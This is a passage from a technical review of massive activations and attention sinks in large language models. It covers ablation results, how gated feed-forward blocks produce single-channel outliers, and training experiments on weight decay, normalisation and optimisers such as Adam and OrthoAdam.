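Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal at the published coordinates in five models, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. The damage looked smaller on a multiple-choice science test, where OLMo-7B's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.5%.

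The paper also reports no effect in five other models and concludes that the phenomenon is not universal. But in those models Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the down projections without checking whether those weights produced large activations. Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights are mostly dispensable. Owen and colleagues found that two of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, do collapse when their massive activations are set to zero, so Subramanian and colleagues may have missed the important weights by choosing the largest ones.

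Results for mixture-of-experts models are similarly ambiguous. Wesel (2025) removed candidate super weights from several such models in a small test described in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text, and its attention to the first token also fell. In the other models, large activations remained after the edit, so Wesel may not have found their source.

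### Dependence and necessity

These edits can show that a finished model depends on its outliers, but not that training had to produce them. In Pythia-410m, the main outlier channels are in place less than 3% of the way through training, so the later blocks learn almost everything with large values already present. Removing those values gives these blocks inputs unlike any they have learned to handle. A collapse in performance may mean only that the rest of the network has adapted to a constant it could have done without.

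Disabling BERT-base's two outlier channels did little harm when the model was fine-tuned afterwards and could adjust. OLMo-2-7B works without massive activations. Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 without them, and it matched the ordinary version's training performance.

A harmless edit is also hard to interpret. Other channels may compensate for the removed value, as the three channels in Pythia-410m partly do for each other, or a later block may restore it. To show that a model does not use its massive activations, an experimenter would have to confirm that they stay absent through the remaining layers and that no other channel has taken their place.

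## How a trained model produces the outlier and the sink

Editing a trained model shows that it depends on its massive activations, but not how it produces them. In 2026 several teams traced the computation block by block and compared it with the weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the most complete account, based mainly on LLaMA2-7B. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector turns towards a particular direction. An early feed-forward block responds to that direction by writing very large values into a few channels. Normalisation then turns every token with such values into almost the same vector, and many attention heads give that vector most of their attention.

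### The first token attends only to itself

When a head processes the first token, the softmax has only one score to work with, so the weight is 1 whatever the score is. Each head therefore returns the token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

$$\text{Attn}(x_1) = M x_1, \qquad M = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token's normalised vector, $W_V^{(h)}$ produces the value vector in head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ maps it back to the residual stream. The first token goes through the same linear map in every text, whereas any later token receives a mixture that depends on the text before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map moves the first token towards the direction that triggers the next step. Their main evidence is that nearly every token in the vocabulary gets a massive activation when it is in first position.

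In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 texts without the beginning-of-sequence marker, so that the texts began with different ordinary tokens. After two layers, the vectors at the first position all pointed in nearly the same direction.

They also explain how the first token differs from the others before any feed-forward block has amplified it. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and share a component $\alpha$ along one common direction, but are otherwise random. If a token attends to earlier tokens with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the result $c$ is

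$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens, the sum is 1/16, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the length falls to about 0.54 because the random parts partly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the first attention block's output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at index 64. But at the second token it is 0.82, only 6% below the first. Length alone is therefore a weak signal, and the direction of the output probably matters more.

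Peng and colleagues describe better evidence from another team's experiment. When that team prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, the token became a sink. Increasing the variance of the token's attention output also made it a sink, but scaling up its vector did not. So isolation can create a sink at any position, and the first token is special because the causal mask always isolates it.

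In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) fed artificial vectors into the first position. If a vector was short enough, it produced a massive activation whichever of the tested directions it pointed in, even though it matched no token in the vocabulary. This is probably because pre-norm rescales the vector before the attention block, so the block's output is about equally large however short the vector is. When that output is added to a short vector, the vector has little influence on the sum.

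Mistral does not fit this account well. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the marker lowers the sink ratio from 93.69% to 89.40%, and the loss is confined to the first two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the ratio falls from 87.45% to 1.87%. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a training method in which each token attends only to a window of recent ones, so the first token often drops out of view and the model never learns to use its position. They did not test this by training a model with and without the window. Position alone is not enough to produce the sink in this model, and the marker's own vector presumably provides the right direction.

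### A feed-forward block that squares its input

A step-up block is the block that first writes the massive activation into the residual stream. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, it is always a gated feed-forward block. Such a block has thousands of hidden units. Unit $i$ multiplies two projections of the input, $g_i \cdot x$ and $u_i \cdot x$, after passing the first through a function called SiLU. The output in channel $k$ is a weighted sum over the units:

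$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$D$ is the down projection. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and nearly erases large negative ones, so 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03. In the step-up block of LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes little for tokens that get massive activations. Treating it as the identity turns each output into a quadratic form:

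$$y_k \approx x^{\top} S_k\, x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i D_{ki}\left(g_i u_i^{\top} + u_i g_i^{\top}\right)$$

$S_k$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and the output is a sum of squared projections:

$$y_k \approx \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot x)^2$$

In most channels no eigenvalue stands out. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so only its term matters. Its eigenvector $s_\star$ is the trigger direction. RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels and the learned gains are merged into $g_i$ and $u_i$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and the trigger direction, then $s_\star \cdot x = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and

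$$y_k \approx \lambda_\star\,(s_\star \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The paper's last expression, $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, should be $\lambda_\star(\sqrt{d}\cos\theta)^2$. The line before it is correct, so the missing square looks like a slip, but the difference is large. With 4,096 channels and an illustrative eigenvalue of 1, a token with a cosine of 0.8 to the trigger direction gets an output of about 2,621, close to the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 gets about 10. The printed formula would give about 51 and 3, which would not explain why one token's value reaches the thousands while the others stay small.

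The squared projection also explains why the affected channels become large together. In LLaMA2-7B, their matrices $S_k$ have almost the same leading eigenvector, so a token that aligns with it produces large values in all of them, and the ratio between those values depends only on the eigenvalues. The two main channels average 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token, a ratio of about −1.7. A weaker alignment would shrink both values without changing this ratio.

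The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units that have exceptionally large weights in the down projection and nearly parallel vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$. If $u_i = c\,g_i$, the unit contributes $D_{ki}\,c\,(g_i \cdot x)^2$, which is a scaled squared projection onto one direction. The super weight is one of these large down-projection weights, which helps explain why removing it does so much damage. *House of Cards* traced massive activations to these hidden units and their input weights in 2024 but did not derive the quadratic form.

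### Testing the trigger direction

Ngnawé and colleagues tested this account in vision-language models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model. Some image tokens in these models also get massive activations, in the same channels as the first text token but usually in a later block. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for the input direction that maximises the block's output in those channels, using only the block's weights and the sign of the output, without assuming that SiLU acts as the identity. In all six underlying language models, five from Qwen and one from Mistral, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the leading eigenvector.

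The quadratic form gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$ because squaring discards the sign. In the full function, SiLU suppresses one of the two, so a vector pointing opposite to the trigger direction does not act as a trigger.

The trigger direction also predicts which image tokens will be affected. At the input to the block, these tokens had a median cosine of 0.08 to 0.62 with the trigger, depending on the model, while 99% of other tokens were below 0.05. The eigenvalue must be very large in the model where the median was only 0.08. When Ngnawé and colleagues removed only the trigger component from the block's input, massive activations on unaltered images disappeared in six of the ten models that had them and became less common in the rest. Outputs stayed essentially the same in eight of the ten. This is good causal evidence for the trigger direction, although mostly for blocks that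 act on image tokens rather than on the first text token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that in LLaMA2-7B, the matrices $S_k$ are exceptionally large only in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations. This claim needs qualifying, because a block whose weights allow it to write massive values does so only when certain vectors reach it. Ngnawé and colleagues found several such blocks in each language model, and in three of the six models, image tokens passed through between one and fifteen of them without triggering them.

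The channel lists in the same study also suggest that some language models with different names are not fully independent. Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both have their massive activations in channels 458 and 2570. Two unrelated models with 3,584 channels each would have the same pair by chance about once in 6.4 million cases, so one was probably initialised from the other.

### How the value persists and disappears

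After the step-up block writes the massive activation, the value persists in the residual stream because the middle blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these channels. Step-down blocks near the end then cancel it.

The table lists the blocks that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified. F stands for a feed-forward block, A stands for an attention block, and the number is the layer.

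| Model | Layers | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | F2 | F31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | F4 | F39, A40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | F4, F5 | F27, A28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | F5 | F45, F46, F47, A48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | F7 | F35, F36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | F7 | A40 |

In LLaMA3-8B, the feed-forward block of the last layer cancels the massive activation.

Every step-up block is a feed-forward block, but four of the six models in the table use an attention block for at least part of the cancellation, and Qwen3-14B uses only attention blocks. The quadratic formula cannot describe these attention blocks. However, the first token's normalised vector is nearly the same in every text by that point, so the fixed linear map that attention applies to it could produce a constant of the right size and sign for the cancellation.

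### From large value to constant vector

Before the next attention block reads the token, RMSNorm rescales it. Take a vector with 4,096 channels, two massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and values of about 0.2 everywhere else. Its root mean square is

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

Dividing by 46.4 gives:

| Channel | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
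|---|---|---|
| First massive activation | 2,557 | 55.1 |
| Second massive activation | −1,507 | −32.5 |
| Each of the other 4,094 | about 0.2 | about 0.004 |

No normalised value can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, because that is the length of the whole vector. The two large channels account for all but about 0.002% of the squared length. Two tokens with the same massive activations could therefore differ completely in the other 4,094 channels and still have a cosine above 0.9999 after normalisation. If both massive activations in one token were 10% smaller, its normalised vector would hardly change, because the ratio between them would be the same.

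In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of tokens that get massive activations differ from one another before the step-up block, but afterwards their cosine similarity is close to 1. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for the first token of Qwen3-4B across inputs from several kinds of task.

### From constant vector to attention sink

A head computes each token's key by multiplying its normalised vector by a matrix $W_K$. When only two channels matter, the key depends on only two rows of that matrix, $w_a$ and $w_b$:

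$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55.1\, w_a - 32.5\, w_b$$

The rows are fixed after training, so a head gets almost the same key from this token in every text. If the queries from ordinary tokens point towards that key, the token consistently gets a high score and becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries are no closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the same massive activation produces no sink.

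The sink's score does not have to be extreme. If the other 63 tokens in a 64-token text all have the same score, the sink receives 90% of the attention when its score is higher than theirs by $\ln(9 \times 63) \approx 6.3$. In a text of 4,096 tokens, its score must be higher by about 10.5.

The evidence for this step is thinner than for the earlier ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate it with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of queries and keys from one head with a sink and one without, but t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves distances between groups. Their derivation also leaves out Llama's position encoding, under which even a constant key does not receive a constant score. The path from trigger to constant vector is well supported, but explaining why so many heads have queries that match this vector requires studying training rather than the finished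 weights.

A sink can also form without massive activations, as it can in models trained with other forms of normalisation. Fixing the large channels removed the sink in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined versions of GPT-2 with the normalisation removed. In the ordinary models, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without normalisation, its length stays similar to that of other tokens, but the paper suggests that some attention bias towards it may remain. The paper also attributes the growth in layer 3 to an attention head, so the feed-forward account may not apply to GPT-2.

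### Delimiters and image tokens

Full stops and line breaks can have massive activations even though they have other tokens to attend to. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the input vectors of these tokens are largest in the channels where RMSNorm has a high gain. Their normalised vectors are therefore unusually long, and in many early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them. Their attention output then contains almost nothing from other tokens, as is the case for the first token, and the same fixed linear map turns them towards the trigger direction.

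This explains why delimiters are candidates, but not why only the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations, since later full stops start from the same input vector. Similarly, putting a marker at the start in Mistral-7B removes the massive activation from the first delimiter, although the delimiter has not changed. Earlier tokens must therefore affect whether a delimiter has massive activations. For instance, a delimiter might attend less to itself when an earlier token already draws attention.

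Image tokens reach the trigger differently. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an image token gets its massive activation ten layers after the first text token does. By then the first token is already a sink, and in most of the models with visual massive activations, the affected image tokens give it 51% to 79% of their attention. When Ngnawé and colleagues blocked that attention, the image token's massive activation disappeared on at least 75% of images in every model but one. In that model, only three images had a visual massive activation, and it disappeared on two of them. The blocked attention went to other image tokens, whose value vectors were 1.9 to 6.5 times larger, and the extra information they added kept the token from reaching the trigger.

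The causal mask isolates the first token. Delimiters are isolated because they attend to themselves, and image tokens because they attend to an existing sink that adds little to them. For image tokens, the sink therefore helps to cause the massive activation, which reverses the usual order, where the massive activation leads to the sink.

This third route does not occur in every model. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 25 vision-language models on 300 images each and found visual massive activations in only ten, although all the underlying language models have massive activations on text. The largest ratio to the median was at least 5,278 in each of those ten models and at most 877 in the other fifteen, so any threshold between those values gives the same count.

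### A single layer or a single channel

Two other papers from 2026 describe the origin of massive activations in different terms. Shi and colleagues attribute the activations to a single "massive emergence layer", where normalisation and feed-forward weights act together. Mao, Chen and colleagues, in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, attribute them to a single channel in the feed-forward block's input.

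| Account | Models tested | Studied most closely | What sets off the massive activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Seven, from Llama and Qwen | LLaMA2-7B | Alignment with a trigger direction |
| Shi and colleagues | Ten, from Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek | Qwen3-4B | Gains and feed-forward weights that favour the same channels |
| Mao and colleagues | Six, from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek | Llama-3.2-1B | A large value in one input channel |

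Shi and colleagues found that in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token much more than other tokens, mainly in channels with high gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Removing this normalisation made the massive activation much smaller. With the feed-forward block removed, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded later. Some other block must therefore be able to produce large values too, which weakens the claim that one layer explains everything.

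Shi and colleagues place the onset of massive activations at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B, which all match earlier results. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned one, later than other studies suggest. Peng and colleagues found that the first token's direction had already converged after two layers in the base model, and Mao and colleagues place the jump in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same design. Instruction tuning also rarely moves massive activations in other models. Shi and colleagues may have identified a later peak in Llama rather than the onset.

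They also report that massive activations appear again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but don't explain why. In Qwen3-8B, the last two layers cancel the massive activation. If the 4B model works the same way, its last two layers should produce large outputs.

Mao and colleagues examined the input to the step-up block in Llama-3.2-1B. At the first token of a random sequence, channel 894 had a value of 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. At the four other tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. They then gave the block random vectors and found that moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations in the output, while moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not.

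The weights explain this result. If one input channel $i$ has a very large value $x$ and the rest stay fixed, the two projections in hidden unit $j$ are approximately $xG_{ji}$ and $xU_{ji}$, where $G$ and $U$ are the matrices with rows $g_j$ and $u_j$. When $xG_{ji}$ is positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged, and otherwise the unit drops out. The output is therefore approximately

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,xG_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,U_{ji}\,D_{:,j}$$

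where $D_{:,j}$ is the column of the down projection that belongs to unit $j$. For channel 894, a single unit, number 1417, accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients, and its column is itself concentrated in the massive activation channels. In the other five models, two or three units share this role. The channel number differs between models, and in three of the six its value has to be strongly negative rather than positive.

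Mao and colleagues present this as an alternative to the quadratic account, because treating SiLU as the identity works poorly in most of their models. Across all hidden units, they found a cosine similarity between the values before and after SiLU of 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This shows that the approximation fails for the block as a whole, but not that it fails for the few units that produce the massive activation, and the formula by Mao and colleagues relies on SiLU leaving those units almost unchanged. Ngnawé and colleagues found a near-perfect match with the full function in other Qwen models, which also suggests that the approximation gets the trigger direction right.

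The two formulas describe the same computation. If one hidden unit dominates and its two input vectors are parallel, the trigger direction is the direction of those vectors. If the token's input is also concentrated in one channel, the squared projection reduces to a constant times the square of that channel's value. A gating channel is then the largest coordinate of the trigger direction, or at least the one that contributes most to the projection for first tokens.

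An experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the direction is the better description. They overwrote channel 894 at the first token in ten sentences and measured attention to that token in the next layer. The channel's normal value there is 8.8, and the first token then receives 89% of the attention on average. That share stayed near 89% when they lowered the channel to zero, and even to −2.5. It dropped to about 46% only at −7.5 and below, and at −25 they confirmed that the massive activations had gone. Ordinary tokens have values near zero in this channel and do not become sinks, so the first token's other channels must be enough to keep its sink in place without a large value in this one.

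The three accounts therefore mostly describe one mechanism at different levels of detail, and Shi and colleagues add that the gains before the block matter too. All three cover pre-norm models with gated feed-forward blocks, and none explains the slower build-up that Owen and colleagues saw in Phi-2 and OPT. None of these teams has compared models trained from different seeds, so we don't know whether a retrained LLaMA2-7B would again use one dominant direction in layer 2 or rely on several blocks, as Qwen2.5-7B does.

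## Training experiments on optimisers, normalisation and feed-forward blocks

To find which part of the training recipe causes massive activations, researchers train models from scratch and change one part at a time. Tracing the computation inside a finished model shows only how it produces them. In the largest such training study, changing the normalisation cut the largest activation about 40-fold but left the attention sink almost intact. Other experiments suggest that the optimiser and normalisation together cause large values to concentrate in single channels.

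### One baseline, fifteen variations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with Llama's design on 100 billion tokens of web text. This baseline has a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. (Their list of settings gives 5,000 steps of two million tokens, which makes only 10 billion, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.) They then retrained the model with one change at a time:

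| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate a quarter as high | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate half as high | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate twice as high | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate four times as high | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
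| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Shorter memory of squared gradients (β₂ = 0.9) | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| Longer memory of squared gradients (β₂ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Ungated feed-forward block (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
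| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Their sink ratio is slightly less strict than Gu and colleagues' because it counts a head if any token in the first half of the text, not just the first token, receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. Even so, the baseline's ratio is only half what Gu and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B. Longer training probably explains much of the gap, since LLaMA2-7B was trained on far more text and doubling the training text in these experiments raises the ratio by 17 points.

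No optimiser setting removes massive activations or attention sinks, but the two respond differently. Doubling the amount of training text raises the sink ratio and halves the largest activation. Removing weight decay triples the largest activation and lowers the sink ratio to 33.8%. Once a massive activation dominates its token's vector, normalisation cancels any further growth before the next block, so there is no reason to expect a larger value to produce a stronger sink.

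Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose the sink ratio as an indicator of how well the optimisation is working. Among the four runs with a higher or lower learning rate, the one with the best perplexity also has the highest ratio, which fits this idea, but other results do not. Keeping the learning rate constant raised the ratio to 56.8% but made perplexity worse, and the GeLU model has the same perplexity as the baseline with a ratio 23 percentage points higher.

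Each row reports a single training run, so a gap of two or three points between sink ratios could easily be chance. A 40-fold drop in the largest activation is almost certainly too large to be chance.

### Feed-forward blocks without the quadratic form

The quadratic formula for the step-up block depends on a gated design that multiplies two projections of the input. It does not apply to the older GeLU block, which has only one projection. The GeLU model's largest activation is still nearly as large as the baseline's, so quadratic amplification can produce massive activations but is not required for them.

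With a linear feed-forward block, or with attention blocks alone, the largest values stay below 700 and build up over many layers. With an ungated GeLU block, they still jump in a single step. The lack of gating therefore doesn't explain the slow build-up in Phi-2 and OPT, which also have ungated feed-forward blocks.

### Sinks without massive activations

The normalisation experiments separate the two phenomena most clearly. The first, called sandwich normalisation, adds a second RMSNorm after each block:

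$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Block}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$$

The largest activation falls from 3,818 to 520, while the sink ratio barely changes, from 46.0% to 44.7%. At a gain of 1, a normalised value in this model cannot exceed 64, so no single block can write a value in the thousands. Reaching a total of 520 takes at least nine blocks, or gains above 1.

The query-key variant still normalises each block's output, but on the input side it normalises only the queries and keys. The largest activation falls to 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. The experiment can't establish this, because the variant also removes input normalisation from the value vectors and the feed-forward block. They took the idea for this variant from the OLMo series, and OLMo-2-7B was the only model without massive activations in the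 survey by Owen and colleagues. Normalisation is therefore a good candidate for what changed between the first OLMo models and OLMo 2.

DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that treats each channel separately:

$$\bar{x}_i = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + \beta_i$$

where the model learns $\alpha$, $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$. The function squashes a value of 2,622 to about 1 before scaling, but it leaves the other channels of that token alone. RMSNorm would shrink them almost to nothing. A massive activation can therefore no longer turn its token into a nearly constant vector, and the largest value in this model is only 153. The sink ratio nevertheless rises to 61.0%.

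So sinks can survive without massive activations. The first token remains the sink in the DynamicTanh model, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not work out how. In the editing experiments, Llama-3-8B lost its sink when Li fixed its three largest channels. The two results are compatible if a model learns to build its sink by whatever means its architecture allows. Llama-3-8B would then have learned to rely on those channels, while a model that never had such channels would have learned another way.

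The phrase "without massive activations" needs a qualification, however. The paper reports no medians for these models, so we cannot apply the usual test of whether an activation is at least 1,000 times the median. By size alone, only the query-key variant falls below the threshold of 100.

Residual connections also matter, because they carry large values from one block to the next. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports that without these connections, massive activations still emerge in early layers but mostly do not reach later ones.

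### Weight decay and the height of the peak

Removing weight decay tripled the largest activation at seven billion parameters, but two settings are too few to show how activation size varies with decay. McClendon and colleagues tested four decay coefficients $\lambda$, from 0.05 to 0.4, in their 51-million-parameter model. The peak size of the massive activation scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so cutting the decay to a quarter roughly doubles the peak. Stronger decay also made the activation peak earlier. Without decay, it did not peak before the run ended.

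They explain this as a balance between two forces on the weights $w$ that write to the channel. The optimiser lengthens $w$ and weight decay shortens it. If the optimiser's push weakens in proportion to the length that $w$ has already reached, then

$$\frac{d\lVert w\rVert}{dt} \approx \eta\left(\frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert} - \lambda \lVert w\rVert\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ a constant. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at $\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$. If the activation is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$, its peak scales as $\lambda^{-1/2}$.

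McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/\lVert w\rVert$ because it reproduces the exponent they had measured, so the sweep does not test the model. Their direct observation that $\lVert w\rVert$ grows as the square root of time in the early phase is better support, because the equation implies this growth while decay is still negligible.

The balance does not explain why the activation later declines. At a decay of 0.1, the weights kept growing during the decline, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, for reasons McClendon and colleagues don't know.

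A separate test resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay. The typical activation kept rising without decay and fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation only levelled off at that learning rate, so the test shows the effect of decay on activations in general rather than on the outlier.

The small scale of these experiments limits what we can conclude from them about large models. The weights and ratios above imply an activation of about 45 at the start of the decline, well below the usual threshold of 100. Nobody has repeated the sweep in a model with billions of parameters. The seven-billion-parameter result is in the same direction as the sweep's, and so is the finding in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that more weight decay makes a model easier to store in 8 bits.

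### Why outliers lie along single channels

A rotated transformer computes the same outputs as the original, so nothing in the architecture requires a large value to sit in one channel rather than spread over thousands. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the part of training that breaks this symmetry. They measured how strongly a token's vector $x$ concentrates in a few of its $d$ channels with its kurtosis:

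$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over channels. If the model stored its features in random directions, the values in a vector would follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The maximum is close to $d$. A vector like the first token's in LLaMA2-7B, with 2,557 and −1,507 in two of 4,096 channels and about 0.2 elsewhere, has a kurtosis of about 2,500.

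Their own model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those channels exceeded 6, and kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3, so kurtosis detects alignment with channels.

They first tested LayerNorm, which applies a separate gain to each channel and subtracts the average across channels. A version with one shared gain and no subtraction performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

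Rounding errors were another suspect, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Elhage and colleagues rotated the finished model and found that its loss changed by much less than it does between seeds. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks:

- With one rotation shared by all blocks, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3. In the coordinates that the blocks used, the outliers looked much like the ordinary model's.
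- With a different rotation for every read and write, the stream again had a kurtosis of about 3, and only slight outliers remained in the blocks' coordinates.

Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, so a model does not need outliers in single channels to predict text well. The second result also suggests that the blocks jointly create the alignment, since the alignment nearly disappears when they no longer share coordinates. Kurtosis measures only how concentrated the activations are in a few channels, so a token in these models could still have an unusually long vector spread over all channels.

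That left Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $\bar g$, and of its square, $v$, and updates

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division is separate for every weight, which is why a rotated model trains differently under Adam. Plain gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient itself, so rotating the model simply rotates the step. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only by elimination and did not train a model with another optimiser.

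### Changing the optimiser

A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, compared Adam with SGD at 12 million parameters and found outlier channels only with Adam. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues made the same comparison at 130 million parameters and also tested OrthoAdam, a modified Adam. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It does not change the model's architecture or rotate its weights.

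Most of these runs include two other changes: an RMSNorm with a single gain for all channels, and softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can give every token little attention.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Single gain | Yes | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | Single gain | Yes | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
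| SGD with momentum | Single gain | Yes | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | Single gain | Yes | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | Single gain | Yes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| OrthoAdam | Single gain | No | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Gain per channel | Yes | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737.2 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Yes | 26.6 | 188.4 | 514.6 |

RMSProp is a simpler relative of Adam that also scales each weight's update separately. The two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. The model trained using SGD with momentum reached a better perplexity than the Adam model, so its lack of outliers is not a sign that it failed to learn.

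The last three rows weaken the claim that Adam alone causes the outliers. OrthoAdam removes them only when combined with softmax-1 and a single gain shared by all channels. With a separate gain per channel, it gives a higher kurtosis than ordinary Adam, which has 230.4 in the same configuration. One explanation is that separate gains give each channel a distinct role again, regardless of the optimiser.

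Kaul and colleagues also measured the first token separately from the rest, which roughly separates massive activations from outlier dimensions. The last column shows how often a head attends most to the first token.

| Model, 130 million parameters | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token attended to most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% |
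| | Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% |
| | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% |
| | Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% |
| Llama2 design | None | 435.0 | 170.0 | 10.5% |
| | Softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1.6% |
| | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 | 10.3% |
| | Both | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.7% |

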